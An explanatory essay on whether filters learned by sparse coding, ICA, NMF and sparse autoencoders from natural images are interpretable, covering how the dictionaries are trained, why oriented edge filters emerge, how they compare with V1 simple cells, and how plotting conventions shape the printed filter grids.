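# Are learned sparse filters interpretable? What edge, corner, colour-opponent and centre-surround filters show about unsupervised features

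## What a learned filter is and what it means to understand one

A learned filter is a small pattern of light and dark, or of colours, that a computer program finds by adjusting numbers until they describe a large collection of images well. Researchers usually print a set of filters as a grid of small squares, one per filter. When the images are photographs of natural scenes, many of the squares show familiar patterns: short slanted edges, bars, spots inside a contrasting ring, and patches of blue beside yellow. The program learns these without being given a description of an edge or a spot. Whether the grid shows what images consist of, and whether someone who can read it understands what the program learned, depends on what the numbers in each square do and on what "understand" means, since people use the word for quite different claims.

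### Rebuilding a patch from a few patterns

The raw material is the patch, a small square of an image that the program handles as a list of pixel values. A grey patch 16 pixels on a side is a list of 256 numbers. In 1996, at Cornell University, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, cut such patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and looked for a fixed set of patterns from which they could rebuild any of them. Their model is a plain weighted sum:

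x ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

Here x is the patch. Each φ is a basis function, a pattern the same size as the patch, and the set of basis functions is the dictionary. Each a is a coefficient, which sets how strongly its basis function enters the sum; a negative coefficient adds the pattern with light and dark swapped. After training, the dictionary stays fixed, while the coefficients change from patch to patch. The printed grid normally shows the dictionary. The weights that turn a patch into a coefficient are generally a different set of patterns.

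A dictionary of 256 single-pixel patterns can rebuild any patch perfectly, but its coefficients just repeat the pixel values. Olshausen and Field therefore also required sparseness, meaning that only a few coefficients should differ clearly from zero for any one patch. Their training procedure minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. One penalty they tried is the sum of log(1 + a²), which is lower when the same total energy is in one coefficient than when it is split between two. Two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while one of 1.41 and one of zero give log 3, or about 1.10.

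The learning is unsupervised because the only target is the patch itself. Nobody labels patches "edge" or "sky", and the cost has no term for either. After about 400,000 patch presentations, Olshausen and Field had a stable dictionary of 192 basis functions, most of them confined to a small part of the patch, oriented, and tuned to a particular coarseness of detail. They measured the code's sparseness by its kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large. At a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the kurtosis was 20 with the learned dictionary and 7 with the random patterns that training started from. Because the penalty makes the code fairly sparse even with random patterns, sparseness alone is weak evidence that a dictionary fits the images.

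A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more basis functions than the input has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, count the effective dimensions, the directions in which the patches actually vary, which can be fewer than the pixels. An overcomplete dictionary can represent the same patch exactly in more than one way. For example, if the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the first two patterns at strength 1 each can rebuild a two-pixel patch with the values (1, 1), and so can the third alone at strength 1.41. The sparseness penalty favours the single pattern here, but it may not always clearly favour one code. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in their book-length survey *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, point out that the elements of learned dictionaries overlap heavily and warn that the code for a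 given patch may not be unique.

Researchers often whiten the patches before training, which means rescaling the data so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and most of the variance lies in broad, gradual changes, so an error measure on raw pixels mainly depends on how well those changes are reproduced. Whitening reduces the coarse variation and amplifies the fine variation, which makes edges stand out. When Mairal and colleagues only subtracted each grey patch's average brightness, their dictionary mixed broad, smooth patterns with small oriented ones. When they whitened the patches, only the small oriented ones appeared. They describe dictionary learning as making no prior assumption about the data beyond parsimony, which seems a little overstated given that comparison. Training uses no labels,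 but researchers still choose the weighted sum, the penalty and the preprocessing.

An older method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the patches vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The resulting coefficients are uncorrelated, but PCA does not optimise for sparsity. On patches of natural images, it produces wave-like patterns that spread across the whole patch, whereas sparse coding produces small edges and bars.

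### Why people compare filters with cells

The comparison with biology was the original reason for the experiment. A receptive field is the pattern of input that raises or lowers a unit's response, and experimenters find it by presenting stimuli and recording the response. Many cells in the retina respond one way to light in a particular spot and the opposite way to light in the ring around it. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells, called simple cells, that respond mainly to edges and bars at a particular angle. These cells are in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. In 1961, Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons encode their natural input economically. If that is right, a program that searches for an economical code for natural images should produce something like the receptive fields of real cells.

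Earlier unsupervised learning methods had not produced a full set of filters that were localised, oriented and selective for scale. Olshausen and Field showed that requiring sparseness and faithful reconstruction was enough to produce one. They then mapped their model's receptive fields as a physiologist would map a cell's, by presenting a single bright pixel at each position and recording each coefficient. The receptive fields closely resembled the basis functions. The match with V1 was decent but not exact. The learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 for simple cells, and covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, against about 1.5.

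Mairal and colleagues regard the resemblance between learned filters and simple cells as support for the standard description of those cells, but not as strong evidence that the brain runs a process like the model. They add that little is known about early visual cortex in any case. This second remark matters more for interpreting a filter, because the function of the V1 cells it resembles is still partly an open question.

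Four families of filter come up again and again in these comparisons:

- Oriented edge filters are light on one side of a line and dark on the other, or have a light or dark bar along it, and they fade out towards the ends.
- Centre-surround filters have a central spot of one sign and a ring of the opposite sign, much like the retinal cells just described.
- Colour-opponent filters respond with opposite signs to two colours, such as blue and yellow or red and green.
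- Corner and cross filters contain two edges or bars that meet or intersect inside the same small square.

### Four claims behind one word

Someone who points at a square in the grid and calls the filter interpretable may be making any of these claims:

- A person can name the picture.
- The name predicts when the unit responds and when it does not.
- The filter matches something real, either a cause in the scenes or, where the dictionary describes another network, a unit of that network's computation.
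- The filter does an identifiable job for later processing.

People easily move from one of these claims to another without noticing, because the evidence for the claim about naming takes only a glance at the picture, while the evidence for the others is much harder to get. For example, one filter might be dark on the left, light on the right, and grey towards the borders of its square. Almost anyone would call it a vertical edge.

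A filter's name can describe its picture correctly and still fail to predict its response, because the units in a sparse code compete. Suppose the dictionary contains a vertical edge and a second edge, shifted by a pixel and slightly tilted. Scale both patterns to length 1 and let their overlap, the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, be 0.8. Now present a patch identical to the tilted edge. As a simple template, the vertical edge scores 0.8 on this patch, so a person who had seen only its picture would expect a strong response. But in the model of Olshausen and Field, a unit's drive is its own match to the patch minus a term for each other active unit, equal to the overlap between the two units times the other unit's coefficient. The tilted edge takes a coefficient close to 1, so the vertical edge's drive is about 0.8 − 0.8 × 1, or zero, and its unit stays almost silent. Olshausen and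 Field give this kind of extra selectivity as the main reason why their spot-mapped receptive fields differ at all from the basis functions.

With PCA, by contrast, a component's response is perfectly predictable, but its pattern does not match the content of the scenes. Components do not compete, so anyone who has the pattern can calculate its response to any patch by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. A component that is dark on one side and light on the other looks like a blurred vertical edge. Yet Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking components from noise that had the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural images but randomly shuffled phases, which left no edges or objects. Mairal and colleagues got the familiar wave patterns from a hand-drawn picture of a tiger. They trace these patterns, including the apparent edge, to the translation invariance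 that comes from cutting patches from anywhere in an image. The correlation between two pixels then depends only on the displacement between them, and the principal components of such data are approximately sine waves whatever the images depict.

Sparse dictionaries have a better record on this point, though the clean evidence comes from artificial images. Olshausen and Field built three sets of training images from known ingredients, using single pixels for one, wave gratings for another and overlapping Gabor functions for the third. A Gabor function is a sine wave under a bell-shaped envelope, and is the usual mathematical description of an oriented edge or bar. The procedure started from random patterns each time and recovered the ingredients. So where images are sparse sums of patterns, the learned dictionary can correspond to the true causes. Photographs of woodland are not such sums,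 because objects hide one another instead of adding up. A vertical step in brightness may also be the side of a trunk, the border of a shadow or a stripe on a leaf. A filter could respond consistently to all of these and still match no single cause, and nobody has a list of a photograph's true causes to check it against. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a sparse dictionary from a trained network's internal activations instead of from pixel values. Their dictionary elements would have to match parts of the network's own computation.

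Even if the vertical-edge filter does track something real, such as the outlines of tree trunks, that does not establish how later processing uses it. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from the shading in their images. Its units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cortical cells that physiologists commonly took for edge or bar detectors, and that nobody had associated with shading. Someone who saw only pictures of the receptive fields would have labelled these units edge detectors, although they helped measure curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one also has to know a unit's "projective field", the connections it makes with units at later stages. Their result shows that a familiar receptive field is compatible with more than one function, so a picture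 of a filter is not enough to establish what the filter does. It does not show that cells in V1 compute shape from shading.

If someone learns a dictionary from patches and only prints it, no later stage uses it, so the question of its use doesn't arise until someone adds a task. According to Mairal and colleagues, it was long uncertain whether these readable structures were useful for any prediction task. They date the change to 2006, when Michael Elad and Michal Aharon removed noise from photographs by rebuilding each overlapping patch from a few dictionary elements and averaging the results, and matched or beat the best methods of the day. That is good evidence that the dictionary as a whole is useful, but it doesn't show what the vertical edge in particular does, or whether the elements people can name contributed any more than the ones they can't.

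## How sparse dictionaries are learned and why they produce oriented edges

A vertical edge appears in the learned dictionary although no step of the training specifies edges. It must come from the objective function, the procedure that minimizes it, or the photographs.

### Two nested loops

For one patch x, Olshausen and Field add up two terms:

cost = ‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty on the coefficients. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and S is the penalty function. On photographs they used the logarithm from the earlier example, S(z) = log(1 + z²). They also tried |z| and −exp(−z²), with qualitatively similar results. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), a workshop paper, interprets the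 penalty as a prior, an assumption about how often coefficients of each size occur. The logarithm corresponds to a Cauchy distribution and |z| to an exponential one. Both distributions put most coefficients near zero and allow a few large ones.

Training runs two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop the dictionary stays fixed, and the program looks for the coefficients of the current patch by moving each of them in the direction that lowers the cost:

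change in aᵢ ∝ φᵢ·r − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The residual r is the part of the patch that the current reconstruction leaves out. The product φᵢ·r multiplies the basis function and the residual pixel by pixel and sums the results, and S′ is the slope of the penalty (a factor of 2 is absorbed into λ). φᵢ·r is large when the residual still contains the pattern φᵢ. This is why the overlapping edges described above compete. Once the tilted edge has accounted for the patch, the residual has nothing left for the vertical edge to match.

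The second part pushes coefficients towards zero. With σ = 1, the slope of the logarithmic penalty is about 0.2 for a coefficient of 0.1 and also for a coefficient of 10. That push is twice the size of the small coefficient but a fiftieth of the large one, so weak coefficients shrink to almost nothing while strong ones hardly change. The slope vanishes at zero, so the logarithmic penalty leaves many coefficients tiny instead of exactly zero. The penalty |z| pushes equally hard at every size and does produce exact zeros. Mairal and colleagues explain that when the basis functions are at right angles to one another, the solution for |z| is soft-thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each match and sets any match smaller than that amount to zero. Later researchers used penalties closer to a simple count of the active coefficients. *Beyond ℓ₁ sparse coding in V1* (2023)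 reports that such penalties gave sparser codes than |z| at the same quality of reconstruction.

The outer loop changes the dictionary. After 100 patches the program updates every basis function by

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ r⟩

where η is a small step size and the angle brackets denote the average over those patches. In words, each basis function absorbs a little of whatever was left over when it was active. Suppose a basis function is a short edge, and the patches that activate it usually contain a somewhat longer one. The missing ends then appear in the residual again and again with the same sign, and the edge grows. Leftovers that differ from patch to patch mostly cancel in the average. A random starting pattern can turn into an edge this way if edges are what keeps recurring in the residuals.

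In this scheme, the penalty can fall without the code becoming any sparser. If every basis function doubled in length and every coefficient halved, the reconstruction would stay the same but the penalty would be lower. Olshausen and Field prevent this by adjusting the length of each basis function during training so that all coefficients keep the same variance.

Neither loop is guaranteed to find the best dictionary. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) classes the procedure as a local search heuristic, because the objective is not convex in the dictionary and the coefficients together. The objective can therefore have several local minima, and where training ends may depend on where it starts. Theorists have since designed algorithms that provably recover the dictionary in reasonable time, under assumptions about how the data were generated.

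### From photographs and from known ingredients

Olshausen and Field filtered each of the ten 512 by 512 pixel training photographs before cutting out 16 by 16 patches. The filter multiplies the strength of each spatial frequency f, in cycles per picture, by f·exp(−(f/200)⁴). The factor f whitens the image, since strength in natural scenes falls off roughly as 1/f. The exponential removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts. With λ/σ set to 0.14, the 192 basis functions settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 presentations.

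The dictionary contained a few coarse patterns that spread across the patch, as well as the small, oriented ones. Together they covered the available positions, angles and scales. Besides the rise in kurtosis, Olshausen and Field report that the entropy of the coefficients fell from 4.6 bits with random patterns to 4.0 bits with learned ones. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to specify one coefficient to a fixed precision. They did not find the edges surprising, because in their view the edges reflect the localised, oriented structures in natural images.

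They tested this kind of inference on artificial images. For the sets made of pixels and of gratings, they drew each component's strength independently from an exponential distribution, so most strengths were near zero and a few were large. The algorithm recovered the pixels and gratings as readily as the Gabor functions, so the edges don't come from the penalty or the update rule alone. If photographs were sparse sums of dots or waves, the learned filters would presumably be dots or waves too.

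Concluding that photographs are made of edges is a much bigger step. All three artificial sets obey the model exactly, because their ingredients add up and their strengths vary independently. Photographs aren't sums of ingredients, and the strengths of their edges aren't independent, because a single contour can activate several edge units in a row. The algorithm would still return 192 basis functions from such data, because it always returns the number requested. These would be patterns that happen to give a compact description, which doesn't show whether a true list of ingredients existed. I think edges recur in photographs strongly enough to make a compact vocabulary for small patches.

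### Edges as independent components

A second method reaches similar filters from a different starting point. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each patch as a mixture:

x = As, s = Wx

The vector s holds the unknown source strengths, and the columns of the matrix A are the basis functions that the sources add to the patch. The rows of W are the encoding filters that recover the sources. In the standard case there are as many sources as dimensions, W is the inverse of A, and the reconstruction is exact. ICA optimizes W to make the entries of s as statistically independent as possible. Independence is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated because it rules out every statistical relation between coefficients, including the tendency of two uncorrelated coefficients to be large in magnitude on the same patches.

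The rows of W generally look different from the columns of A. For example, if the only two columns of A are the vertical edge v and the tilted edge t from the earlier example, each of length 1 and with an overlap of 0.8, the encoding filter that recovers the strength of the vertical edge is approximately 2.8v − 2.2t. It gives 1 on a patch equal to v and 0 on a patch equal to t. So ICA also separates overlapping edges, but with fixed weights, and each response is still a weighted sum of the pixels. An overcomplete sparse code has no such fixed weights. Olshausen and Field point out that its responses depart from linearity because the penalty keeps only the basis functions needed for each input active, and they offer this as a possible explanation for weak non-linearities in simple cells.

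In *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) learn filters with infomax, an algorithm that adjusts W so that the outputs, after a non-linear squashing, carry as much information as possible about the input. An earlier conference version (Bell and Sejnowski, 1996) describes the resulting filters as localised and oriented, with some resembling Gabor functions and the filters of Olshausen and Field. The outputs were also sparser than those of PCA filters. The title somewhat overstates what the method can do, because infomax makes the outputs only as independent as a linear transformation of the patch allows. It would return a full set of components even if no linear transformation could make them truly independent.

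Independence and sparseness lead to similar filters because both favour non-Gaussian projections. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, so a projection that isolates one source should look less Gaussian than one that mixes several. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, define ICA as a search for the direction w along which the projection w·x is least Gaussian, as measured, for instance, by kurtosis. In photographs, the strongly non-Gaussian projections are sparse, meaning they are close to zero on most patches and large on a few. If the sources were Gaussian, the whitened data would look the same from every direction, and ICA could not identify the sources.

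The amount of data the search needs depends on the strength of that departure. For artificial data with one hidden non-Gaussian direction in d dimensions, Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of d⁴ samples, while no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer than on the order of d². For a 16 by 16 patch, d is 256, so d² is about 65,000 and d⁴ about 4.3 billion. Yet on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with on the order of d² samples, which they attribute to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images.

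### The same cost in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder applies the same trade-off to the activations of a trained network. In its standard form it computes

f = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, the rows of E are the encoding filters, the columns of D are the basis functions, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since no coefficient fᵢ can be negative, the penalty is the same as the |z| penalty above. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a paper on the geometry of SAEs, explains that this penalty is usually chosen because minimising the number of active coefficients directly is computationally intractable in general. The loophole with the lengths exists here too, and people who train SAEs commonly close it by fixing the length of every column of D.

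The two methods differ mainly in how they compute the coefficients. Olshausen and Field run a search for every patch, whereas an SAE does one multiplication and one cut-off. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) describes a design in between, which searches for the codes during training and trains an encoder to predict them. If the basis functions were all at right angles, an SAE could compute the same non-negative coefficients as the search, because a ReLU unit with a negative offset performs exactly the soft-thresholding described above. But SAE dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning they have more patterns than dimensions, so the patterns cannot all be at right angles. Encoding weights such as 2.8v − 2.2t can cancel some of the overlaps, but no fixed set of weights can cancel all of them. The cut-off has to handle the rest, and it may let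 a unit respond to a neighbour's pattern or silence a unit that a full search would have used. An SAE may therefore assign different coefficients than sparse coding does for the same dictionary and input, even though they share an objective.

### Why the filters are small and oriented

To see what the penalty does, suppose a whitened 16 by 16 patch contains one vertical line, one pixel wide, with the value 1 along the line and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty is logarithmic with σ = 1.

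- Single pixels need 16 coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 16 log 2, or about 11.1.
- Sine waves need at least nine waves, because so thin a line contains every frequency across it equally. The penalty is at least 9.1.
- One basis function shaped like the line needs a single coefficient of 4, and the penalty is log 17, or about 2.8.

If lines and edges are common in the data, patterns that are both localised and oriented can represent it with far fewer nonzero coefficients than pixels, which have no orientation, or waves, which are not localised.

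The example would favour lines as long as the patch, while the learned edges are short. Real contours bend, and a dictionary of 192 patterns has to serve every position and angle, so a long straight template would seldom fit. In a related argument, Olshausen and Field describe a perfectly straight step edge as a sum of waves of all frequencies whose phases line up at the edge. Along a curved, irregular contour the phases line up only locally, and Field had shown earlier that filters with a bandwidth of about one to two octaves capture this local alignment best.

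Methods that use only the correlations between pairs of pixels, such as PCA, cannot pick up any of this, because those correlations determine the strength of each frequency but not its phase. Identifying an orientation takes at least three points. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They recorded the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then generated a new picture by flipping pixels until its statistics came close to the recorded ones. The new picture had no lines. When they instead recorded the joint statistics of 3 by 3 blocks, the new picture did contain short oriented strokes.

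The cleanest evidence that sparseness matters for orientation comes from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method rebuilds data as a weighted sum in which neither the basis functions nor the coefficients may be negative, so patterns can only add and never cancel. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, applied it to natural patches after removing coarse variation and splitting each patch into a channel for brighter-than-average values and one for darker-than-average values. Plain NMF gave circular blobs. He then fixed the sparseness of each basis function's coefficients across the patches, using the measure

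sparseness = (√n − Σ|hⱼ| / √Σhⱼ²) / (√n − 1)

where h₁ to hₙ are the coefficients of one basis function on the n patches. The measure is 0 when all the coefficients are equal in size and 1 when only one of them differs from zero. Hoyer set it to 0.85. For 10,000 patches, that is the value of a basis function used equally strongly on about 250 of them and not at all on the others. With this constraint, the same kind of data gave oriented, Gabor-like features that represent edges and lines.

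Sparse coefficients can also produce large basis functions, as Hoyer's experiments with faces show. On a set of well-aligned face photographs, plain NMF produced local parts such as mouths and noses. When he constrained the coefficients to a sparseness of 0.8, the basis functions covered the whole face. If only a few basis functions may be active for each image, each has to represent more of it, and in aligned faces the pattern that recurs is a face. Sparse coefficients therefore yield whatever large pieces recur in the data, and in patches cut from random places in a landscape, the largest such pieces are short stretches of edge.

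Localised filters also arise in networks trained without a sparseness penalty. Ricci and colleagues followed the first layer of three image classifiers during training on ImageNet. The kurtosis of the filters' outputs rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and Gabor-like filters formed in the same period in AlexNet, the classifier whose filters they displayed. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, isolated the cause in a simpler setting. They generated random 28 by 28 images with sharp borders between light and dark regions and trained a network of 100 hidden units to tell images with finer structure from images with coarser structure. About half the units developed localised receptive fields and the rest developed wave patterns. When they repeated the training on blurry-looking Gaussian images with the same pairwise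 correlations, the network was nearly as accurate, but all its units developed wave patterns. In a simplified model with a single unit, localisation disappeared when they removed the part of the learning equation that depends on fourth-order statistics. These statistics relate four pixels at a time and, once the pairwise part is subtracted, are zero for Gaussian data.

Non-Gaussian data do not guarantee localised filters, though. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) derived the early learning dynamics of a single ReLU unit on this kind of task. They found that the unit becomes localised when individual pixel values have clearly negative excess kurtosis, meaning they cluster around two extremes, as in a picture of solid light and dark regions. With clearly positive excess kurtosis, the unit learns a wave. This is the kurtosis of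 the pixels, whereas Olshausen and Field measured the kurtosis of the coefficients. The outcome hardly varied over 30 random starting points. A broad class of distributions with elliptical contours also gave waves, even in a case where the kurtosis of the unit's input was infinite. ICA, however, found localised filters in data with strongly positive excess kurtosis, because it works with any departure from the Gaussian. Localised filters can therefore arise through at least two mechanisms with different conditions, and Lufkin and colleagues leave the comparison on natural images to future work.

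There may be a third explanation. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) obtains localised centre-surround filters and attributes their small size to a ban on negative values combined with short-range correlations in the images. The training images follow the "dead leaves" model, in which regions of uniform brightness meet at sharp boundaries. These images are also strongly non-Gaussian, so the experiment does not separate this explanation from the others.

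None of these theories explains orientation. The dead-leaves data have only one dimension, so a filter cannot have an angle, and Lufkin and colleagues state that their model does not produce orientation selectivity. They suggest that noise in the input may be one of the things it lacks. The case that sparseness causes *oriented* filters therefore rests mainly on simulations such as Hoyer's and on the informal argument about lines. Sparseness is only one of several possible causes of small filters in general. A grid of small edge filters is good evidence that the images contained sharp local structure, but much weaker evidence of which learning rule was used.

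### The Gabor function and the cells of V1

Comparing hundreds of filters by eye is unreliable, so researchers usually fit each one with a Gabor function and compare the fitted numbers. At the pixel with coordinates (x, y), the function has the value

g(x, y) = K exp(−u²/2w² − v²/2l²) cos(2πfu + ψ)

u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The filter's centre is (x₀, y₀). The angle θ rotates the coordinates so that u runs across the stripes and v runs along them. The cosine produces the stripes, f sets how many there are per pixel, and the exponential is the bell-shaped envelope, with width w across the stripes and length l along them. The phase ψ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At ψ = 0 the filter is symmetric and looks like a bar, and at ψ = 90° it looks like an edge, light on one side and dark on the other. K sets the overall strength. These eight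 numbers replace the 256 weights of a 16 by 16 filter. *Measuring Streetscape Complexity Based on the Statistics of Local Contrast* uses such fits to summarise 255 ICA filters learned from 100,000 patches, plotting each as a dot by its angle and frequency.

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so a filter that responds at half strength or more from frequency 10 to frequency 20 has a bandwidth of one octave. The bandwidth of a Gabor function depends only on the product of w and f, which determines how many stripes fit under the envelope. Olshausen and Field found an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves for the learned filters and give 1.5 octaves for simple cells. If both are measured at half strength, the filters' envelope is about 1.2 cycles wide at half its height and the cells' is about 0.9, so the learned filters have slightly more stripes.

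Later measurements found a more systematic discrepancy. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, recorded from V1 in macaque monkeys and confirmed that two-dimensional Gabor functions describe the receptive fields of simple cells well. The cells fell into a symmetric group and an antisymmetric group, and those sharply tuned for orientation and frequency tended to be antisymmetric, like edges. He then compared the cells with the filters that ICA and sparse coding predict. Hunter and Hibbard (2016), in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, summarise his finding that the ICA filters were significantly more narrowly tuned than the cells in both frequency and orientation. The filters therefore have the same general form as the receptive fields but differ in their typical proportions.

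Filters learned from pairs of images, one for each eye, also differ from biological ones. Hunter and Hibbard report that the offsets between the left-eye and right-eye halves of ICA filters cluster at whole and half multiples of the filter's wavelength, a bias that physiologists have not found in mammalian visual cortex. The share of filters with opposite contrast in the two eyes is also larger in ICA than the share of such cells in macaque V1.

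A different sparseness constraint may reduce the mismatch. Hunter and Hibbard cite later work by Olshausen in which a penalty on the summed size of all responses gave filters as broadly tuned as those in V1. But if the tuning depends on the penalty, and researchers choose the penalty partly because its filters resemble those in V1, then a close match is weaker evidence that the cortex minimises that penalty.

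## How a filter is turned into a picture

A vertical edge in a printed grid may show a unit's basis function or its encoding filter, the weights that compute the unit's coefficient. Researchers print both as grey squares of the same size, but the two can look quite different for the same unit.

### The pattern a unit adds and the weights that detect it

ICA is the simplest case because both sets of patterns are fixed, as the columns of A and the rows of its inverse W. Suppose that the average patch is zero and that the coefficients in s are independent, each with variance 1. Let C be the pixel covariance, the table of average products between the values of every pair of pixels. Writing ᵀ for swapping rows and columns,

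C = ⟨xxᵀ⟩ = A⟨ssᵀ⟩Aᵀ = AAᵀ

because ⟨ssᵀ⟩ is the identity matrix when the coefficients are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Multiplying by Wᵀ then gives

CWᵀ = AAᵀWᵀ = A(WA)ᵀ = A

For a single unit, this becomes φᵢ = Cwᵢ, where φᵢ is the unit's basis function and wᵢ is its encoding filter. Since the unit's coefficient is sᵢ = wᵢ·x, Cwᵢ equals ⟨x sᵢ⟩, the average of all patches, each weighted by the unit's response to it. So the encoding filter computes the response, and the basis function is the image content that accompanies that response on average.

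A two-pixel example shows how a basis function differs from its encoding filter. Let the basis functions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Inverting the matrix gives the encoding filters (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first unit brightens only the left pixel, but its coefficient is the left pixel's value minus three quarters of the right pixel's. The subtraction removes the second unit's contribution to the left pixel, which is 0.6 for every 0.8 it adds on the right. When the first unit is drawn as a picture, its basis function is a bright pixel next to a neutral one, while its encoding filter is a bright pixel next to a dark one, which many people would call an edge.

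Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so multiplying a pattern by C blurs it, and going from the basis function back to the encoding filter sharpens it. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado analysed this in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images* for FastICA with kurtosis as its measure. They show that the encoding filters can be written in terms of the principal components with the least variance. In natural images those components contain the finest detail, so all the encoding filters are high-pass, meaning they respond to fine variation and largely ignore gradual changes.

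The distinction also matters when comparing papers. An image classifier such as AlexNet has no basis functions because it never reconstructs its input, so a picture of its first layer shows encoding weights. Olshausen and Field's well-known grid shows basis functions. Physiologists estimate receptive fields from measured responses, so these belong with the encoding filters.

### Pixels or whitened pixels

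Researchers who whiten their patches before training must choose whether to show the filters as they apply to the whitened data or to the original pixels. Patches can be whitened in many ways because, as Bell and Sejnowski note, decorrelation has no unique solution without further constraints. For images, researchers generally use symmetric whitening, which multiplies the patch by C^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) explain in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that, among non-orthogonal decorrelating transformations, symmetric whitening stays closest to the original representation. Each number in the whitened patch therefore still corresponds to a location in the original patch.

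Whitened data have the identity matrix as their covariance, so A = CWᵀ becomes A = Wᵀ, and a unit's basis function and encoding filter are the same pattern, v. Translated back to the original pixels, the basis function is C^(1/2)v, a blurred version, and the encoding filter is C^(−1/2)v, a sharpened one. The two units of the example then have three pictures each:

| | Basis function, original pixels | Either pattern, whitened pixels | Encoding filter, original pixels |
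|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | (0.95, −0.32) | (1, −0.75) |
| Unit 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.32, 0.95) | (0, 1.25) |

Eichhorn and colleagues showed their ICA basis functions in both unwhitened and whitened space, and describe using whitened space as common practice. They drew a random decorrelating transformation in the same way. Its patterns had a limited range of spatial frequencies but no other regular structure, so the drawing method alone does not produce the oriented edges.

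Olshausen and Field's grid is close to the whitened kind, because its basis functions rebuild the filtered photographs. To rebuild an unfiltered photograph, we would have to undo the filter in each basis function, which would make the function look broader and softer. Readers who mistake the printed edges for pieces of an ordinary photograph will overestimate how sharp those pieces are.

Basis functions and encoding filters coincide in whitened space only if the coefficients are uncorrelated, which sparse coding does not enforce. For example, in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Fast and Robust Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Zhang (2016) ran a standard dictionary-learning program on 100,000 whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels, with as many basis functions as pixels. The basis functions had small, Gabor-like shapes. Huang and Zhang then inverted the dictionary to get the encoding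 filters that would reproduce every patch exactly, and found no local Gabor-like filters among them. The program does not use those filters, because it searches for sparse coefficients and tolerates some error. But someone who saw only pictures of the inverse would probably have concluded that the method had learned nothing readable.

### Contrast, order, selection and colour

A filter's weights can have any size, but a screen has a fixed range from black to white. Olshausen and Field stretched each basis function to fill the grey scale and kept zero at the same grey. Huang and Zhang divided each filter by its largest absolute weight. Both rules preserve the filter's shape but discard its size, so a filter with weights around 0.001 shows as much contrast as one with weights around 1. Keeping zero at a fixed grey also lets readers tell positive weights from negative ones. If a program instead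 maps the smallest weight to black and the largest to white, a filter whose weights run from 0.2 to 1 gets a black region although none of its weights is negative.

The discarded sizes are sometimes informative. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, inspected the first layer of an image classifier during training, saw that a few filters dominated the rest, and capped the root-mean-square weight of every filter at 0.1. Stretching each filter to full contrast would have hidden the problem. In ICA, size is partly a convention, because the coefficients can compensate for it. Eichhorn and colleagues use both equal variance for all coefficients and equal length for all basis functions. Under equal variance, a longer basis function contributes more to the patches. That information is in the coefficients when the lengths are equal, so a picture of the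 dictionary cannot show it. The sign is also arbitrary when coefficients can be negative, so a filter that is light on the left and one that is dark on the left may be the same unit, whereas in an SAE they are different units because the coefficients cannot be negative.

PCA ranks its components by variance, and Olshausen and Field printed all 64 components of their 8 by 8 patches in that order. ICA and sparse coding give no such ranking. Authors can sort the filters by angle or frequency, which makes the grid look systematic even though the filters are unchanged.

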